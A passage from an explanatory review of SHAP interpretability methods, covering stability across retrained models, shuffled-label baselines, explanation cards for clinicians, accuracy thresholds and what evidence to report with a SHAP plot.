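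The paper tests the score on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of them relevant. A single XGBoost run ranked four relevant features at the top but gave four others no importance, including the most informative one. With 1,000 runs, the score placed eight of the ten in the top 12. Ten runs also placed eight there, so a few runs can be enough for a useful check. The other two relevant features ranked much lower, at 53rd and 85th with 1,000 runs and 95th and 317th with ten.

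The score combines size and stability, so it does not rank features by the size of their effects alone. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20 if its total is never zero, while one with a median of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 30. Reporting the median and spread separately would avoid this. The score also cannot detect shared errors, so a shortcut that every model uses would rank highly.

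### Comparison with shuffled labels

Global importance averages absolute attributions, which cannot cancel out, so even an irrelevant feature usually has some. An analyst can get a baseline by randomly shuffling the labels among the training cases, which breaks any link with the features, then retraining the model and recalculating global importance. Repeating this many times shows how much importance each feature can get by chance.

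In the random-number experiment of Molnar and colleagues, SHAP gave importance to features even though the model had learned only noise, which shows why a baseline is necessary. They also used PIMP, which applies the shuffled-label test to permutation importance. In simulations with two relevant features and up to 998 irrelevant ones, PIMP always identified both relevant ones, but the number of false discoveries grew considerably with the number of features unless the researchers corrected for multiple tests. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false discovery is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

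The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of features, which gives 0.1% for 50 features. An analyst needs at least 999 shuffles to reach that level, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(number of shuffles + 1). Running that many may be too slow for a large neural network. The evidence for using the method with SHAP is indirect, because PIMP uses a different importance measure.

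The shuffled-label test can rule out chance as the explanation for a feature's importance, but not a shortcut. Shuffling breaks the link between a text marker and the diagnosis, so the marker will look far more important with the real labels. A feature that is merely correlated with a cause can pass for the same reason. The baseline can also be too low if training stops when validation performance no longer improves, because training on shuffled labels may then stop almost immediately.

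### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card to help doctors interpret one patient's attributions from a fixed model, where retraining does not help. The card adds local checks and instructions for interpretation to the SHAP values. The system's provider prepares it, so the doctor does not have to know SHAP's pitfalls.

In their heart disease example, described earlier, the doctor might see that age has a negative attribution for the 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old, and conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would rise with age. This may be wrong, because changing one feature can change the attributions of all the others. If ageing raises the attribution of age by 0.2 but lowers that of exercise-induced chest pain by 0.3, the prediction falls by 0.1. In one of their plots, the attribution of age increased with age among similar patients,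 but the patient's own prediction decreased when only age was changed.

The card uses the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and has a plot for each feature. The plot for age contains:

- the neighbours' attributions for age, which show whether they are stable among similar patients
- a fitted curve, which estimates how age affects the prediction
- two dotted lines, which mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the provider varies each neighbour's age and keeps the other features fixed

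If the dotted lines are close together, the curve roughly describes how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the doctor should not read the curve that way. The card also lists the range of patients it covers. In the example, it covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, among other limits. Without the card, a reader would not know that this "local" explanation covers such a wide range.

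A card cannot correct a poor model. Model B, the earlier lending model that ranked its two features in the wrong order, only adds their effects, so the dotted lines on its card would coincide. The card would describe the model perfectly, even though the model is wrong. The card also doesn't show the effect of retraining, since it uses only one model. If the neighbours' attributions vary widely, the provider could train a smoother model, for example with more weight decay, but would then have to check its predictions again.

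Günther and colleagues have not yet run user studies to test whether cards prevent misinterpretation. They suggest that cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for professional users to interpret their output. Those rules take effect in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products.

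### Is there a minimum accuracy?

A fixed accuracy threshold for using SHAP is hard to defend. Debugging needs no minimum accuracy, since poorly performing models need it most. For conclusions about the data, the right threshold would depend on the best attainable performance, which Molnar and colleagues point out is usually unknown. In the earlier lending example, attributions were exactly right at 57.5% accuracy on one task but a quarter of the right size at 80% accuracy on another.

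A model can pass a high performance threshold and still have bad explanations. *RoSHAP* reports that three train-test splits of a cancer dataset all gave perfect F1 scores but different top three genes. In the XGBoost simulation by Wallsberger and colleagues, the average test AUC was 1.0 both when SAGE usually found the relevant features and when it almost never did.

Comparing models trained on the same data is more defensible. Janizek trained 20 elastic nets, 20 neural networks and 20 XGBoost models on each of two simulated datasets. Across all 60 models for each dataset, lower test error was associated with better discovery of relevant features, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.82. Within each type of model, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.19, and none was statistically significant. Janizek concludes that test error can help to choose which type of model to explain, but not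 necessarily the best model of that type.

The evidence against choosing the highest-scoring model within a type is limited. With 20 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in size to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one. Models of one type also differ less in error than models of different types, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, explaining an ensemble of models of the best type is safer than explaining the one that happened to score highest.

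A reasonable minimum for using SHAP to make claims about the data is that the model predicts new cases better than a constant does. SAGE values add up to this improvement. If it is zero or negative, the features have no net benefit in that model, although a harmful feature may be offsetting a useful one.

The amount of data may be a better warning sign than accuracy. Rules of thumb call for at least 10–15 cases of the rarer class per feature for logistic regression, and 200 for XGBoost. Wallsberger and colleagues' results fit these figures, but they used only four synthetic datasets. A stability threshold can also miss errors. With about five cases of the rarer class per feature, a method that selected features one at a time had a stability of 0.88, well above the usual cut-off of 0.75 for "excellent", but did not consistently find the correct features.

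### What to report with a SHAP plot

Analysts should measure performance on data not used in training and compare it with baselines. Molnar and colleagues recommend cross-validation, repeated if the dataset is small, with a separate inner round of validation if the analyst tunes the model's settings. They also advise starting with a simple model and choosing a complex one only if it predicts substantially better. In the account-number example, the mean squared error is 0.25 for a constant prediction, 0.16 for a model that uses only the missed payment and 0.17 for the full model. The simpler model is therefore better, although both models are 80% accurate.

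The choice of stability check should depend on the question. Molnar and colleagues recommend retraining the model several times if the aim is to learn about the data. A bank that wants to explain its current model only needs to repeat the SHAP calculation, while a scientist studying the causes of default should also retrain the model several times. SAGE software's confidence intervals cover only uncertainty in the calculation, so narrow intervals do not show that a retrained model would give similar values.

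With the plot, the author should also report the removal rule, the SHAP algorithm, the background data and whether the attributions are for probabilities or log-odds, because each can change the result. The other evidence needed depends on what the author claims.

| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| This model uses the feature | Marginal attributions, repeated with new background data |
| The feature improves this model's predictions | SAGE values on test data, with the losses of the model and a constant prediction |
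| The feature is associated with the outcome | The above, plus the spread over retrained models, a shuffled-label baseline and results from another type of model |
| Changing the feature would change the outcome | An experiment, or causal assumptions that the author states and defends |
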